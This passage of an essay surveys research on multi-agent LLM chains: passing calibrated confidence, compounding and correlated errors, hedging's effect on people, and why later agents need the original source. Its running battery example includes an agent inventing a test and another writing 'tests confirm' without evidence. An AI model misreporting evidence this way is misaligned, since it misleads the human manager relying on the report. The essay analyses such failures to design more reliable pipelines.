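Shi and colleagues argue that an agent can use a single number to warn the next agent of a risk, but not to explain it. If C reads "60 per cent", it can't determine whether A doubts the test record or the cooling system, so it can't determine what to check.

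A number is also of little use to C when new evidence arrives. A follow-up paper, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the first agent pass on a list of candidate answers with weights that add up to 1. Suppose A sends its three explanations with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C then learns that the factory has recalled cells from the same batch. On that evidence alone, C would give them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Averaging the two sets gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the second explanation, a fault in the cells, is now the most likely. If A had sent only "60 per cent", C would have had to think of that explanation itself.

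LProp learns how to combine the old weights with the new evidence, and it passes on some internal state for each candidate. It was more accurate than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.831 with LProp and 0.787 with the next best method. Both models tested were small. The list of candidates stays fixed along the chain, so if A didn't list the right explanation, LProp can at best move weight to "something else".

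There is a good case for numbers too, if agents learn to produce them properly. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train each agent to state the probability *c* that its answer is correct. Part of the training rewards the agent with

1 − (*y* − *c*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 for a right answer but only 0.19 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time earns the most on average by stating 0.7, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

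Without these numbers, trained pairs of agents working in sequence averaged 47.5 per cent on three sets of multi-step questions, below the 50.5 per cent of a single trained agent. Fan and colleagues report that passing on trained probabilities raised accuracy above both. However, the training needs questions with known answers, and there is no known answer to whether this battery pack is safe if cooled, so A's number would only be as good as its training on other questions.

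I think the two positions are compatible. A trained number helps C decide whether to check a claim, and a few words about the alternatives help it decide what to check. A short message such as "Safe if cooled, 60 per cent, cooling never tested" gives C both.

### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose each of three agents passes on a claim correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three pass it on correctly with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The user can therefore be misled about one time in seven even when every agent meets a respectable standard, so one false result is weak evidence that any of them was careless.

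Even if the agents' errors aren't independent, the chance that at least one agent makes an error is at most the sum of their error rates, 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the claim survives at least 85 per cent of the time. If the agents always fail on the same claims, it survives 95 per cent of the time.

| Agents, each 95% reliable | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
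| 3 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |

Now add a check after each agent that catches and fixes half of its errors. Each agent then leaves an error 2.5 per cent of the time, and the claim survives with probability 0.975³, or about 0.927. The fixing matters as much as the catching. If the check only halts the chain when it finds an error, the user gets a correct claim 85.7 per cent of the time, a false one 7.0 per cent of the time and no answer 7.3 per cent of the time. That may still be a good trade for a safety claim. (These figures assume that the checks never object to a correct claim.)

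Shared errors do little harm in a simple relay, as the table shows, but they can make a check nearly useless. A checker that is a copy of B may overlook whatever B overlooked, so it could catch half of other agents' errors but hardly any of B's. If every check had this problem, the 0.927 would fall back towards 0.857.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using a different company's model as the checker therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent.

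Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which is worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the vote included weaker models.

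A developer should therefore measure a checker's catch rate on errors that the agents in the chain actually make.

### What a hedge does to its reader

If the doubt survives the whole chain, it still has to help the manager. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people respond to hedges with recordings of a puzzle game. A person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI model picks one and reports what it did. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 participants and asked whether they would accept each move. The model had picked the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

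| Version | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34 per cent of those moves, down from 59 per cent with the description alone. Acceptance of correct moves didn't change significantly.

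No real agent has the correct answers, so the fourth version placed hedges wherever the model's own stated beliefs were most spread out. This put hedges on 13 correct moves, and acceptance of those moves fell from 87 to 49 per cent, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few moves. The hedges on wrong moves had a smaller effect than before, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, these hedges did not clearly improve on a precise description without hedges.

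GPT-4.1's hedges were a poor guide to its errors. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, but so were about 64 per cent of all the moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. Yet the model was not overconfident on average. Across a larger set of moves, its average stated confidence was 55 per cent and it was right 53 per cent of the time. An agent that gave 53 per cent as its confidence in every move would also look well calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which moves to check.

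GPT-4.1 is now old, and the participants were judging recordings with nothing at stake. Still, the study is a warning against telling agents to hedge whenever they feel unsure. A's "not confirmed" is a better hedge because it reports a fact about the evidence that anyone with the test record can verify. Similarly, the precise descriptions expressed no doubt but gave people something to compare with what they had asked for, as "3 of 60 cells overheated" would for the manager.

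### Giving later agents the original source

Participants who could see the board accepted the fewest wrong moves. Later agents in a chain also do much better when they can see what the first agent saw, and without that information they seldom correct a chain that has gone wrong. *MASIF* (2026) classified errors inside multi-agent runs by how the system handled them. A later agent repaired only 1.4 per cent of the errors, and a managing agent redirected the run after 9.8 per cent.

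In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how withholding the source affects accuracy. They split maths problems among several stages, each a separate call to the same model. Each stage after the first saw either the previous stage's output alone or that output together with the original problem. The "tax" is the difference in accuracy between these two arrangements.

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, had the largest loss, at 40.5 points. It solved 55.5 per cent of a set of competition-style problems when later stages were given the problem, and 15.0 per cent when they weren't. A single call that did everything solved 79.5 per cent. On another problem set, giving later stages the problem with nearly every word blanked out recovered nothing, so the benefit came from the content and not from the longer input. The 21 models were all fairly small, but one of the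 newest, Gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points.

Much of the loss came from the wording of one instruction. In a three-stage version, the first stage had to list the numerical quantities and the question. When Bu and colleagues also asked for "every relationship stated between them", Gemma-3-12B's tax fell from 36.5 to 7.0 points, and the tax fell for all nine models tested on those problems. B could likewise be told to keep every condition and every statement about the evidence, which would add only a few words to its output.

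If only one stage can see the source again, it should be the stage after the handoff that loses information. For all seven models tested, this worked better than showing the source to the stage before the loss. On the competition problems, showing it to the earlier stage was slightly worse than not showing it at all. In the battery example, A and B both drop something important, so C should get the test record.

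### Which errors a later agent can undo

In a second paper, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage of a four-stage chain. With Qwen3-14B, the chain then solved about 21 per cent of 120 problems, but 60 per cent when all three later stages could see the original problem. Showing the problem to only the first of those three stages gave most of the improvement and added about 60 tokens to a run of more than 900.

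Passing on the messages from all earlier stages did not substitute for passing on the problem itself. Those messages contained the planted error, so a longer history repeated it. A full conversation history protects against this kind of mistake only if it includes the original source, although many developers would expect any full history to do so.

The researchers also added an inspector, an agent whose job was to find and fix errors. Across four models, an inspector that was shown the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 points compared with one that wasn't. With the two Qwen models, the inspector that wasn't shown the problem changed none of the results. With two others, it lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points when there was no planted error. Adding a checker without giving it the source can therefore be worse than having no checker.

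Bu and colleagues call the deciding factor re-derivability, meaning how much of the information a stage needs can be worked out again from the original. A maths problem is an easy case because it contains everything needed to solve it. The battery record contains only part of what C needs. C could use it to recover the overheating count and see that no test had confirmed A's verdict, but not to work out why the cells overheated. If A had invented the test, as in variant 1, C would look for the record and find none, which ought to be enough to stop it writing "tests confirm". If a faulty thermometer had produced the record, access to the record wouldn't help.

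These experiments also raise the question of whether to use a chain at all. With no planted error, the four-stage chain was clearly less accurate than a single direct call on three of the four models, and not reliably better on the fourth. An agent that reads the test record and answers the manager itself leaves fewer handoffs to investigate.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

An agent can also notice an error and replace it with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined models debating each other and models reviewing their own work, on maths and science questions. When an agent changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the model and task. In the debates, agents changed 1.3 to 21 per cent of answers.

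The researchers counted any changed answer as a detection, including one that an agent had recalculated, so the word overstates what they measured. It is also unclear how much harm the changes did. The paper says that fewer than 2 per cent of them started from a correct answer, which would mean that most replaced one wrong answer with another. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that one small model's accuracy fell by 9 points during a debate. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

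The result shows why the earlier figure of 0.927 is optimistic. Suppose each check still catches half of the errors but replaces only a third of those with the right claim. Each agent then leaves an error about 4.2 per cent of the time (0.05 × (1 − 1/6)), and the claim survives all three agents with probability 0.88, compared with 0.857 without any checks.

Correcting a claim about evidence is easier than correcting a maths answer. C only has to notice that no test supports "tests confirm" and write "no test has confirmed this", which is true whether or not the pack is safe. A developer should therefore let checkers mark a claim as unresolved or send it back without having to produce a better answer.

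### Who is responsible for a check that nobody could make

In variant 4, C saw only "safe if cooled" and couldn't open the test record, so C can't be blamed for failing to compare the two. Whoever designed the handoff decided that C would work without the source, and is responsible for that part of the result. But C is still to blame for writing "tests confirm" if it had no reason to think that B's line came from a test.

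To apply this, an investigator must know what each agent could have seen as well as what it did see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording which agents see raw output and which see only summaries, whether a later agent can ask for more evidence, and which agents can mark a claim as disputed. If C had a duty to check the record and could have requested it but didn't, C breached that duty. If C noticed the gap but its output format allowed only "safe" or "unsafe", the fault lies mostly with the format.

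The investigator can estimate how much the designer's choice mattered by rerunning C with the record added to its input. If, for example, C writes "tests confirm" in all 100 reruns without the record but in only 4 of 100 with it, access to the record would have prevented nearly all of the false claims. The causal model should then include the designer's choice alongside the agents' messages. If C still writes the same thing with the record, the designer's choice made little difference, and the investigator should go back to testing C.

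Designers sometimes have good reason to withhold a source from later agents. The record might contain personal data or be too long for every agent to read. But a designer who withholds it should also limit what those agents may claim. For example, an agent that can't see any tests shouldn't be told to justify its answers, because it can only offer somebody else's summary or its own guess.
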